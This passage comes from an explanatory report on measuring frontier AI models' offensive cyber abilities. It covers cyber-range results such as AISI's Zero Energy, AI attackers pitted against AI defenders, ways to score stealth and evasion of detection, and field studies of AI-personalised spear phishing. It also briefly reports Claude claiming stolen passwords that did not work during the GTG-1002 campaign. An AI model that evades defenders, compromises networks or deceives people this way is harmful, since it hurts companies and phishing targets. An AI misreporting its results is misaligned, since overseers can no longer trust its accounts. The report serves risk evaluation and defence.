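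The May post also covered a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI noted that its estimate of what frontier models can do can change noticeably with later versions of the same model. A test result therefore applies to a particular version, even when the next one keeps the same name.

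A fairly small improvement at each step could produce the doubling from 3 to 6 completions. If the 32 steps were equally hard and the agent got one try at each, an agent that succeeded at 96.3% of the steps it attempted would finish 30% of its runs, and one that succeeded at 98.4% would finish 60%. An agent that succeeded at 90% would finish only about 3%. Real agents can often retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they help explain how a model can go from almost never finishing a range to finishing it most of the time without a comparable jump in any single skill.

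Cooling Tower has fewer than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, but models took longer to solve it. The number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty, partly because it depends on how finely the designers divide the work. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of Cooling Tower, before it reached any industrial equipment, so its failure doesn't show how well it could attack industrial systems.

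### What a larger token budget changes

On these ranges, AISI plots the average number of completed steps against tokens used, up to its limit of 100 million. It found that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits, probably because most of an intrusion consists of searching and failed attempts. An agent that keeps track of what it has already tried can use extra tokens to make progress instead of repeating itself.

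A small token budget can therefore hide much of the difference between an old model and a new one. In a hypothetical example, an older model completes four steps with 10 million tokens and six with 100 million, while a newer model completes eight and 20 with the same budgets. An evaluator would report a gap of four steps using the smaller budget and 14 using the larger one.

The evaluator's budget also need not match what an attacker would spend. If performance is still rising at 100 million tokens, the score underestimates what the model could do for someone willing to pay for more. Stopping there may still be sensible because evaluators have to test many models, but a failed run at that budget is weak evidence that the model couldn't succeed with a larger one.

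### Finding the route and following it

An agent can fail on a range because it never finds the weakness or because it can't exploit the weakness it finds. The total score doesn't distinguish between the two. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) separated them by giving the same systems the same tasks with different amounts of help.

Their benchmark, which anyone can download, has two parts. The web part contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications and tests whether an agent can get a first foothold. The post-exploitation part tests what the agent does next, in eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines. The networks restrict which machines can reach which others, so an agent can't scan everything from its starting point, and they include services without vulnerabilities that an agent can waste time on. Some also contain defences and decoy machines. A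 separate program checks each claim of success against evidence from the machines.

The agent gets one of three levels of help:

| Level | Web part | Post-exploitation part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application's address | The address of the entry point |
| 1 | Also which pages are vulnerable | Also a map of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of each vulnerability | Also specific known vulnerabilities and hints |

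Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold. The best, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the post-exploitation tasks without help. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%.

The doubling on web tasks shows that finding the weakness was an obstacle. But with the hints, GPT-5.5 still failed at two thirds of the web tasks and more than half of the post-exploitation tasks. In both parts, the hints removed only about a fifth of the failures.

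That fraction is approximate, because the hints don't separate discovery from execution cleanly. Even at the highest level of help in the web part, the agent still has to find which input on the page is vulnerable, so some of the remaining failures may come from discovery. In the post-exploitation part, the name of a known vulnerability can help the agent recall published information about how it works, which also helps with execution. An agent with hints also spends fewer steps on searching and has more left for the attack.

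The comparison also matters for judging attacks in which people and models work together, as in the GTG-1002 campaign. An operator who already knows a company's weak points could give a model the same kind of information as this benchmark's hints. If a model scores 16% alone and 33% with hints, the lower figure may understate what it can do for a well-informed attacker.

Scores from AgentCyberRange are not directly comparable with those from The Last Ones. GPT-5.5's 31.7% is the share of post-exploitation tasks it solved, while its 3 out of 10 on The Last Ones counts only complete attacks. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier tests of post-exploitation used small networks or fixed routes, and that The Last Ones isn't available for others to run. The systems they tested missed hidden parts of the applications, gave different results on repeated runs and failed partway through long attack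 chains. The systems also found vulnerabilities that the researchers hadn't included, such as a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images with AI. A scoring program that checks only for the listed vulnerabilities gives no credit for these.

Open benchmarks also risk contamination. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* avoids this risk by keeping its scenarios private. Irregular starts from real incidents, extracts the decisions the attackers faced, and arranges them in an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions for each step. It then builds a new network around the tree.

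The benchmark tests models at three levels. At the task level, the model performs a single action, such as adjusting a piece of code. At the path level, it follows one branch of the tree through several steps. At the campaign level, it faces the whole simulation, with several possible routes and incomplete information. Comparing results across the levels can show where a model fails. If it succeeds at nearly all the single actions in a branch but rarely completes the branch, it has the technical skills but must be failing at planning or at keeping track of what has happened so far.

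Irregular says it is common for models that do well on separate tasks to fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. The benchmark therefore records how runs fail, including wrong turns, dead-end plans, and actions based on false assumptions about the network. Anthropic saw that last problem in GTG-1002's operation, when Claude claimed to have passwords that didn't work. Irregular acknowledges that its measurements of how errors build up over a long run are still coarse and could miss a gradual decline.

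### Zero Energy

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, was built without a known solution, whereas the designers of The Last Ones planted its weaknesses and knew that it could be solved. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) presents Zero Energy as a test of whether models can find and use a route through a company network that specialists designed to resist attack. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

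The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the fictional company manages its Windows machines with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for controlling accounts and permissions. It has three Active Directory installations, called forests, one each for its corporate, management and research networks. Each forest has its own administrators, so taking over one should not automatically give an intruder control of the others.

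The network has other protections that many real companies lack. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated computer. The machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, which makes it harder to forge or read. Security software on the machines blocks activity it recognises as malicious.

The agent started on a machine with standard security-testing tools and a connection to the network, but no login for any of the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research network. To prove it had succeeded, it had to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave the agent no guidance on how to reach this goal, and disconnected the range from the internet.

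AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. The table combines figures from Help Net Security and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost of a success | $168 | $429 | – |

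An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Neither Astra model failed a completed run, so the success rate can't distinguish between them. But GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as its predecessor and cost well under half as much per success. Success rates on Zero Energy were already saturated when AISI first reported on it.

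As with Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alone would have been hard to interpret. But the Astra runs showed that a way in existed, so Sol's failures are evidence about its abilities, at least at the budget it had.

AISI was also struck by how the models handled services they couldn't get past: they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different systems. They also repaired broken tools and built new ones when they had none that worked. Help Net Security reports that this drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography, and that AISI had seen nothing like it on its earlier ranges. Agents had to do some research on Zero Energy, whereas on The Last Ones they could get a long way by recognising familiar weaknesses and applying familiar methods.

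GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI had allowed on the earlier ranges, so the improvement over the spring of 2026 didn't depend on a much larger token budget. At the same price of about $2.30 per million tokens, a run ten times as long would cost under $1,700. That is little compared with a skilled attacker's wages, so cost alone would probably not stop a criminal group from running the model for much longer than AISI did. The figure leaves out everything else the group would need, including access to a model without safeguards.

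### How far the Zero Energy result carries over to real networks

AISI misconfigured a router in the range, which let the agents skip a stage of the attack and affects what the result means. AISI had intended them to start outside the company's internal network and break into its outward-facing machines first. Instead, they could reach protected internal services without doing so, though they still had no logins. Mathur quotes AISI's conclusion that the models started "from a position of assumed compromise".

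Security testers often choose such a starting position deliberately, to learn how much damage an intruder could do after getting in. Zero Energy is still a demanding test of the later part of an intrusion, and the comparison with The Last Ones is fairly sound, since AISI gave agents access to that network too. But the result is not evidence that the models could have got in from outside. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation in the next version and to test both starting positions.

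The misconfigured router makes it harder to say how well the intended defences would have held. If the agents could not have got past the outer machines without it, their success rate on a correctly built range would have been zero, however capable they were inside the network. But real networks have misconfigured routers too. AISI's specialists made this mistake in a small network they had spent months designing, and a busy IT department with thousands of machines has probably made several. Good attackers look for such mistakes, so exploiting this one was arguably a realistic part of the intrusion.

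Other conditions made the range easier for the agents to attack than a well-run network. AISI had to turn off some Windows protections because they didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. One of these was Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets separate from the rest of the operating system. The software also lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards.

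Zero Energy also had no active defenders. Its security software could block some actions automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alarms or shut the intruder out during the 15 or 42 hours the agents had to work. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

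The result may also understate the danger. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI used the models without a human expert to steer them, and it expects that better scaffolds or larger budgets could improve the results. According to Engadget, AISI believes the models can probably do more than it observed.

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is the right choice for measuring capability, because safeguards can fail and someone may steal a model or release one without them. But it means the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do, and they are little guide to how easily an attacker could use the capability today.

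All 23 completed runs succeeded, and all took place on the same network. They show that the two models can compromise this network reliably, but a model might fail on another network that lacks the weakness it used. To estimate what share of networks the models could compromise, evaluators would need to test them on many different networks, ideally with weaknesses as varied as those of real companies.

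Haigh nevertheless said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some proportion of UK company networks on their own, Help Net Security reports. He based this partly on the range and partly on the poor security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters. The reasoning is plausible, since many companies have weaker defences than Zero Energy and "some proportion" is a modest claim. But nobody has tested the models against a representative sample of organisations with those practices.

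### Cloud accounts, real users and old machines

Zero Energy ran entirely on the fictional company's own machines. Help Net Security quotes AISI as acknowledging that this is unusual, because most organisations now rely on outside providers for identity checks and other services. When an employee logs in to such a company, a cloud provider's servers may check the password and decide which systems the employee can open. An intruder then has to deal with the provider's defences too. But one stolen cloud account may open many services at once, without the intruder having to move from machine to machine. A model's success against Active Directory therefore doesn't show whether it would do better or worse against a cloud-based company.

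The range also had no real users. Employees leave passwords in documents, approve login requests without thinking and open attachments from strangers. They also notice when their computer behaves oddly and call the IT department. Without them, the attacker has fewer opportunities but also fewer chances of getting caught.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench partly fills this gap. It includes simulated employees whose caution varies with their role, and in some scenarios the agent has to pick out a password from a meeting recording. An agent that can only attack software would miss those routes. But the results depend on how suspicious Irregular chose to make the employees. If they trust strangers too readily, the model will look more dangerous than it is.

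Most companies have also accumulated old equipment, forgotten accounts and half-finished migrations, none of which Zero Energy had. These usually help an attacker, because old machines often have known vulnerabilities that nobody can patch. But they also make a network harder to understand. In a range of a few dozen machines, the designer included almost everything for a reason. In a company with 20,000 machines, an agent might collect thousands of passwords that no longer work and spend its token budget trying them. AgentCyberRange and CyScenarioBench include some distractions and outdated systems, but far fewer than a large company has.

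### What the attacker wants

A run on Zero Energy ends when the model obtains the administrator's password, but a real attacker would still have work to do. An extortion gang has to work out which data or systems the company cannot do without, then make its threat credible enough that the company pays. A spy has to recognise the few valuable documents among millions of worthless ones. Neither task has a natural equivalent of a flag, because success depends on whether the victim pays or on what the stolen information is worth.

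Evaluators could add some of this to a range. For example, they could place a valuable research file among 100,000 ordinary documents and check whether the agent takes it. This would test whether the agent can recognise valuable information, and a program could still score the result. Judging an extortion attempt would be much harder because it would require a simulated company that decides whether to pay. The score would depend heavily on how the evaluators expect companies to behave.

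Long intrusions, such as espionage operations, are also hard to evaluate. The thieves who attacked Target kept their access for weeks, and some intelligence services try to remain in a network for years. Over that time, administrators change passwords, replace machines and install patches, any of which can cut off an intruder who doesn't adapt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted less than a day on an unchanging network. To test whether an agent could keep access for six months, evaluators would have to simulate six months of ordinary maintenance, either by running the range for that long or by compressing the changes into a few days.

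## Can a model avoid detection when the network is defended?

Defenders can only stop an intrusion they notice, and most rely on several sources of warning. Endpoint software on each computer monitors the programs running there and blocks some of them or raises an alert. A central log collects records of logins and connections from all the machines, which helps defenders spot patterns that are hard to see on any single machine. For example, a failed login on each of 200 computers within a minute suggests that somebody is guessing passwords. Traffic leaving the network can also reveal an intruder. In July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and traced them to its own test agents, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

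Many organisations also set up honeypots, decoy machines or accounts. Because employees have no reason to use them, almost any contact is a warning sign. Honeypots also waste the intruder's time. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an attacker may spend much of a limited budget on decoys instead of real targets.

An alert does little until someone acts on it. Larger organisations have a security operations centre, where analysts sort real attacks from false alarms and respond, for example by locking an account or disconnecting a machine. They have contained the attack once they have cut off the intruder.

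### No defence, detection only, active defenders

An evaluator can run the same attack with no defence, with automated detection only, or with active defenders, who watch the network and respond during the attack. Without a defence, an agent can guess thousands of passwords with no consequence except the tokens it uses. AISI's ranges in the spring of 2026 had no defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as saying that its ranges had no penalties for actions that would trigger alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether Claude Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

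With automated detection, software records alerts and may block some actions, but nobody investigates. Zero Energy is one example, and another is an exercise that AISI ran on a copy of its research platform, with the same detection systems as the live one. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that a researcher should not be able to read. One model found a five-step route for under £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' permissions. The agents probably weren't trying to hide, because AISI was looking for weaknesses in its platform rather than testing stealth. A claim that a model "avoided detection" means little unless the evaluator also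 describes the detection system.

Tests with active defenders are much rarer. In April 2026, AISI said it planned to simulate defended networks with endpoint detection and real-time response. Its newest range, Zero Energy, still lacks real-time response.

### Irregular's flat evasion score

GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion, scoring 52% to Sol's 51% on Irregular's single-skill tasks, although it was better at nearly everything else. It scored 100% in the other two categories, vulnerability exploitation and simulated network attacks. Sol had already reached 94% in network attacks. On CyScenarioBench, where the model has to carry out a whole operation, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra.

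The 52% is an average over very uneven results. Irregular reports that Astra solved 20 of the 22 single-skill tasks at least once. Astra never failed in the other two categories, so the two tasks it never solved must have been evasion tasks, and its success rate on the remaining evasion tasks was above 52%. With so few tasks, a real improvement of several points could easily go unnoticed.

Irregular's assessment doesn't describe the evasion tasks, so it is unclear whether the agent had to evade software, people or both. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the assessment, and a developer has reason to welcome a low evasion score because it makes a new model look less dangerous. But Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, so there is no obvious sign that it played down its results.

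### Honeypots and warnings in AgentCyberRange

In AgentCyberRange, which Liu and colleagues built at Fudan University, only 43 of the 156 internal machines are on the intended attack routes. The other 113 are decoys or supporting services, including honeypots. In some ranges, an AI agent plays the defender and reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins.

The agents coped well with some automatic defences. For example, they could quickly regain access when antivirus software removed a file they depended on. But Liu and colleagues also found that agents repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which could have exposed the attack to real defenders. The researchers didn't count these incidents, so their study can't show which of the six systems was hardest to detect or how visible an average run would have been to a security team.

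The agents also had little reason to avoid detection. Their instructions were to "iterate aggressively", use as many of their 500 steps as possible, and compromise many machines instead of concentrating on one. They earned credit for each compromised machine, and an alert did them no harm unless the simulated defender or the security software got in the way. An agent that spent 100 steps avoiding detection would probably have scored worse on most of the ranges.

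### AI attackers against AI defenders

The most direct evidence comes from two studies by overlapping teams. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to attack two professional training ranges, first with no defender and then with an AI defender. One range represents a technology company. The other is a military exercise that represents a healthcare provider and a government agency.

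The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model. It had administrator passwords, a full description of the network and a 30-minute head start. It could change passwords, block connections and isolate machines.

| Range | Defender | Machines compromised | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
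| Military | None | All 15 | About 48 h over several sessions |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

The drop from 15 machines to none on the military range exaggerates the effect of the defenders, because the undefended attacker had far more time. In one undefended session of 4 hours and 10 minutes, the attacker compromised only three machines. The enterprise comparison has a similar problem, since it uses the better of two undefended sessions. In the other session, several machines crashed and the attacker compromised only six, as many as it later did against Opus 4.6.

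On the military range, alias2-mini also contributed little to its own success. It put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the ones it was defending, and it watched the wrong part of the network. Strong passwords and other existing protections stopped the attacker. Opus 4.6, by contrast, identified the attack within 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get around the block and failed.

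On a simpler range with 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags when there was no defender and none when AI defenders covered the whole network. But the defenders stopped the attacker by making every server unreachable, which would also have shut down a real company's business. A test with active defenders should therefore also check whether legitimate users can still work.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026) reported 20 more experiments on the enterprise and military ranges. Opus 4.6 was again the attacker, with instructions to imitate one of five state-backed hacking groups from Russia, China and North Korea. It played each group once against each defender on each range, and the defender again had a 30-minute head start.

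| Range and defender | Machines compromised in each of the five runs | Runs in which the defender noticed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise, Opus 4.6 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 4 of 5 |
| Enterprise, alias2-mini | 6, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 3 of 5 |
| Military, Opus 4.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 of 5 |
| Military, alias2-mini | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 1 of 2 (no detection result for the other three) |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten enterprise runs as wins for the attacker and none of the military ones. They conclude that the layout of the network decided the outcome. This is plausible because the military range separates its parts much more strictly and the contrast between the ranges is large. But the split is less clean than they suggest. They count two compromised machines as a win for the attacker on the enterprise range and as a successful defence on the military one, where the attacker got through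 only after the defender's session had ended. With only two ranges, it is also hard to separate the effect of the layout from that of other differences, such as password strength.

Detecting the attacker quickly did not reliably help. The fastest detection took eight minutes, but the attacker in that run still compromised all 12 machines, including the defender's own. In another run, the defender never detected the attacker, which still made no progress because the run was on the military range. Balassone and colleagues found that the most useful defensive step was to replace the default passwords on the security tools before the attack began. In 8 of the 10 enterprise runs, attackers used default passwords to take over software meant to help detect them.

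Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed alias2-mini and the scaffold, or CYBER RANGES, which supplied the two ranges. Both companies have a stake in the results, but Balassone and colleagues declare no competing interests. They say alias2-mini achieved the same strategic results as Opus 4.6. This is true only in that both models lost every enterprise run. On average, alias2-mini lost 9.8 machines and Opus 4.6 lost 4.6.

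### How to score stealth

Balassone and colleagues measured the time between the attacker's first visible action and the defender's first reaction. This measure is simple, but an agent can go unnoticed for hours by doing almost nothing. It is also undefined for runs in which nobody notices the attack, and leaving those runs out of the average would make the agent look easier to detect than it was.

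Counting alerts per completed step takes progress into account. An agent that triggers 40 alerts over eight steps averages five per step, while one that triggers 12 over two steps averages six, so the second is noisier relative to its progress despite triggering fewer alerts in total. But alerts are not equally serious, and their number depends on how the defenders configure their software. On the military range, the monitoring software produced 4,157 alerts in the 32 minutes it took Opus 4.6 to identify the attack. Another hundred would hardly have mattered, but a single honeypot alert might be enough to get an analyst's attention.

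The most useful score for estimating risk is the share of runs in which the agent reaches its goal before the defenders contain it. Suppose an agent tries ten times to copy the hypothetical bus company's payroll records. The defenders record when they notice each attack but don't interfere.

| Run | Defenders notice after | Agent copies the records after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes | 3 hours |
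| 2 | 35 minutes | 5 hours |
| 3 | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| 4 | 1 hour | 2.5 hours |
| 5 | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| 6 | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 7 | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| 8 | Never | 5 hours |
| 9 | 40 minutes | Never |
| 10 | 2 hours | Never |

Without interference, the agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. The same behaviour would score lower if defenders intervened. If they stopped every run as soon as they noticed it, only runs 7 and 8 would succeed, for a score of 2 of 10. If they needed two hours to respond, runs 4, 5 and 6 would also succeed, for a score of 5 of 10.

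Even a success rate of 2 in 10 may be enough for a criminal who doesn't care which company pays. If the agent attacked ten similar companies and each attack had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 89%. A spy who needs one particular company's documents is worse off, because a failed attempt may alert that company.

Evaluators can easily calculate such scores from recordings, but the calculation assumes that a contained agent gives up. Only a live test can capture an agent regaining access or a defender making mistakes under pressure. The agents in AgentCyberRange sometimes regained access after the antivirus software had acted. In one of the April runs, the defender alias2-mini changed a login setting and locked itself out of its own machine for the rest of the exercise.

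### Which defender to test against

In the April study, the same attacker on the same enterprise range took about 12 hours when Opus 4.6 was the defender and under five when alias2-mini was. An evaluator who had tested only alias2-mini as the defender might have concluded that active defense made no difference. The comparison was somewhat unfair to alias2-mini, because the researchers had developed the defender's instructions for Opus 4.6.

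Human analysts would be a more natural standard, but they are expensive and vary in skill. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared automated defenders with only five people, three of whom faced one version of an automated attacker and two another. They had a single monitoring dashboard and a form for choosing from a fixed list of responses, whereas a real analyst can also phone an employee to ask about a strange login.

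Defences designed against AI agents complicate the choice further. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes honeypots that add fake files and services based on what the agent has already done, and others that contain hidden instructions meant to disrupt it. An agent might evade an ordinary security team but fall for these honeypots, or the reverse.

AI defenders make it practical to repeat a test many times. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also say the test should not saturate, because attackers and defenders both improve as models do. But this makes scores from different years hard to compare. If an attacker wins 30% of runs against this year's defender and its successor wins 30% against next year's, the successor may be far more dangerous to a company that hasn't upgraded its defences. To measure how much attackers have improved, evaluators would need to keep at least one defender unchanged, even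 though newer attackers will eventually beat it every time.

### Unable to be quiet, or never asked to be?

These results could mean that detection is still an obstacle for AI attackers. Irregular's evasion score stayed flat while the other scores rose, and Liu and colleagues' agents kept touching honeypots. Balassone and colleagues saw none of the usual hiding methods in any of their 20 experiments, even though several of the groups they told the model to imitate are known for them. Scanning the network and guessing passwords, which are among the easiest activities to spot, gave most of the attackers away.

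Alternatively, the agents may seldom have needed stealth and had little encouragement to use it. AISI's early ranges did not penalise alerts, AgentCyberRange rewarded speed, and the attackers on the enterprise range won even when the defender had noticed them. Instructions can also make a large difference. *Say Shibboleth* cites an attacking agent, Rouxii, that correctly identified honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed signs to look for, and in 19% when it did not. Balassone and colleagues did not test whether prompts that focus on stealth would make their attackers quieter, leaving that to future work.

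The evidence supports a limited version of the first reading, that agents are noisy by default. It is much weaker evidence of how quiet they could be. A lack of encouragement to evade detection is least likely to explain Irregular's result, because its tasks were meant to test evasion, but there were only a few tasks and they are not described. Another limitation is that the AgentCyberRange study and the experiments with AI defenders used models older than GPT-6 Astra.

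A fairly simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Evaluators would run a current model many times on one range against an unchanging defender that can contain it. The prompt would state only the goal in half the runs, and in the other half would add that the run ends if the defender cuts the model off. If the warning made the model much more successful, earlier tests without one would have underestimated it. If the warning made no difference even with a large token budget, evaluators would have more reason to think that the model can't yet stay hidden from that defender.

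## How well can models deceive people, and how can that be tested?

An attacker who can't break into a company's software may be able to deceive its staff instead. Social engineering means deceiving people into revealing information or taking an action. Its best-known form is phishing. A generic phishing email, such as a warning that the recipient's mailbox is full, goes unchanged to thousands of people. Spear phishing uses details about one person, such as inviting a marine biologist to a workshop on the fish she studies. In voice phishing, the attacker phones the victim.

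The more convincing forms of deception have been limited by the labour they require. Someone has to research each target of a spear-phishing campaign, and a caller can hold only one conversation at a time. A model could do both jobs for many victims at once. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) already describes a system that runs the whole phone call.

Evaluators can't automatically check whether a phishing email works, as they can with an exploit. The same email may fool one researcher but not her colleague, and either might react differently on a busier day. To find out how well it works, evaluators have to send it to people and see how they respond.

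### Two field experiments with emails

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 people, mainly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The control group received an adapted spam email about a research workshop. The second group received an email that the researchers wrote themselves, using established advice on persuasion. It appeared to come from a well-known academic looking for collaborators.

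For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for each person and wrote an email about that person's work. The researchers did not intervene in one group and corrected the tool's mistakes in the other. The tool relied mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude wrote the emails. Both models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what models of late 2026 can do.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular security training. The researchers searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. Of these, 3,310 received a personalised email from an automated system of small open-weight models. A researcher with experience of phishing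 wrote to another 100 by hand, spending five minutes researching each person and two minutes writing the email. Everyone else received a generic email, either a password-reset notice based on earlier training exercises or a survey invitation that GPT-4o had written.

Both teams counted how many people clicked the link in the email.

| Type of email | 101 campus volunteers | 7,741 university employees |
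|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | – | 3.7% |
| Human expert | 54% (same email for the whole group) | 24.2% (separate email for each of 100 people) |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI, with human corrections | 56% | – |

Among people with public information online, automated personalisation slightly less than doubled the click rate in Czybik and colleagues' study. In that group, 330 of 3,310 personalised emails got a click (10.0%), compared with 32 of 600 generic ones (5.3%). Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate. *AI Goes Phishing*, an account by BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, puts the increase at 2.4 times in one place and three times in another. All these figures are too high because the personalised emails went only to people with public information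 online, while most of the generic ones went to people without any, who were less likely to click on a generic email.

Having more information about a target didn't help the automated system. It got clicks from over 12% of the people with short or medium-length profiles but only 6.3% of those with the longest ones. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles until the emails became vague. But the measured difference is small, with the typical email reusing 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% in a shorter one. People with long profiles may instead differ from the others in how they treat email. Professors, for example, may get so many conference invitations that they ignore most of them. The long-profile group didn't click significantly less on generic emails, but only about 180 of them received one, too few to rule out this explanation.

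### Why the studies disagree about human experts

The AI did as well as the human experts in the smaller experiment, but in the larger one, the human-written emails had more than twice the click rate of the automated ones.

One reason is that Heiding and colleagues sent the same expert email to all 24 people in the group, while Czybik and colleagues' expert wrote a different email for each person. Heiding and colleagues' email suited a university audience but didn't mention anyone's own research, so their experiment compared individually tailored AI emails with a human email for a general academic reader. They also tried to match the AI's work by hand for four targets, but only to measure the time, which was about 34 minutes per target.

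The AI emails also differed. Heiding and colleagues used two of the leading models of their time, whereas Czybik and colleagues used models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Czybik and colleagues wanted to imitate an attacker who avoids commercial services, and the university's privacy rules also required local models. In a small trial with volunteers, they found ChatGPT produced better profiles.

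The smaller experiment also had too few participants to establish that AI and experts are equally good. The click rates correspond to 13 of 24 people for the expert email and 14 of 26 for the automated ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the AI doing about 28 percentage points worse to about 27 points better. A formatting mistake adds to the uncertainty, because it made the link run on through the rest of the text in 11 of the expert emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. This difference may be due to chance, but if the mistake attracted clicks, the expert email would have done worse without it.

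The human advantage in the larger experiment is harder to attribute to chance. Although only 99 handwritten emails arrived, the confidence interval for their click rate runs from about 17% to 34%, well above the automated system's 10%. But one person wrote all the handwritten emails, so the result may not apply to other experts.

There is little reason to treat the handwritten emails as an upper limit on what better models could achieve, as Czybik and colleagues do. Their expert had seven minutes per email, and in that time a model can read far more about a target and compare many drafts. Neither team tested a leading model against an expert who wrote to each person individually, so their results don't show which is better.

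An earlier experiment with 112 people shows how much the results depend on the human baseline. According to Czybik and colleagues' summary of *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), GPT-4's emails got click rates of up to 44%, and emails by people using psychological techniques got up to 79%. The next year, the rate for automated emails rose ten points to 54%, but the gap closed mostly because the human rate fell by 25 points. People probably hadn't become worse at phishing, since the two experiments used different participants and emails.

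### The price of a click

Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to produce 4,010 personalised emails, or $0.03 each. At a 10% click rate, a click costs about $0.30.

Handwritten emails cost more despite their higher click rate. Each takes seven minutes, which costs about $4 per email and $17 per click at the average American wage, which Heiding and colleagues put at $34.55 an hour. At the global average wage they use, $2.25 an hour, a click costs about $1.10. Automation therefore saves much more for an attacker who would otherwise pay American wages.

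Cost per click can be misleading, though, because generic phishing is cheap too. An attacker can write one email and send it to any number of people. Heiding and colleagues estimate that sending costs about one cent per email, because spam filters learn to block an address and the attacker has to buy new ones. With a click rate of 4.1%, a generic click would cost about $0.24. Adding the same cent to the personalised emails raises their cost to $0.40 per click. Personalisation helps by getting more clicks from a limited number of targets. If all 3,310 employees had received a generic email and clicked at the like-for-like rate of 5.3%, the attacker would have got about 177 clicks instead of 330. The extra 153 clicks cost about $100, or $0.65 each, which is little for someone who wants to get into one particular organisation.

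To estimate whether phishing is profitable, Heiding and colleagues multiply the click rate by the chance that a click leads to a payment and by the average payment, then subtract the cost of the email. They assume an average payment of $136. They found no credible figure for how often a click on a phishing email leads to a payment, so they borrowed one from online marketing, where the median is 2.35%.

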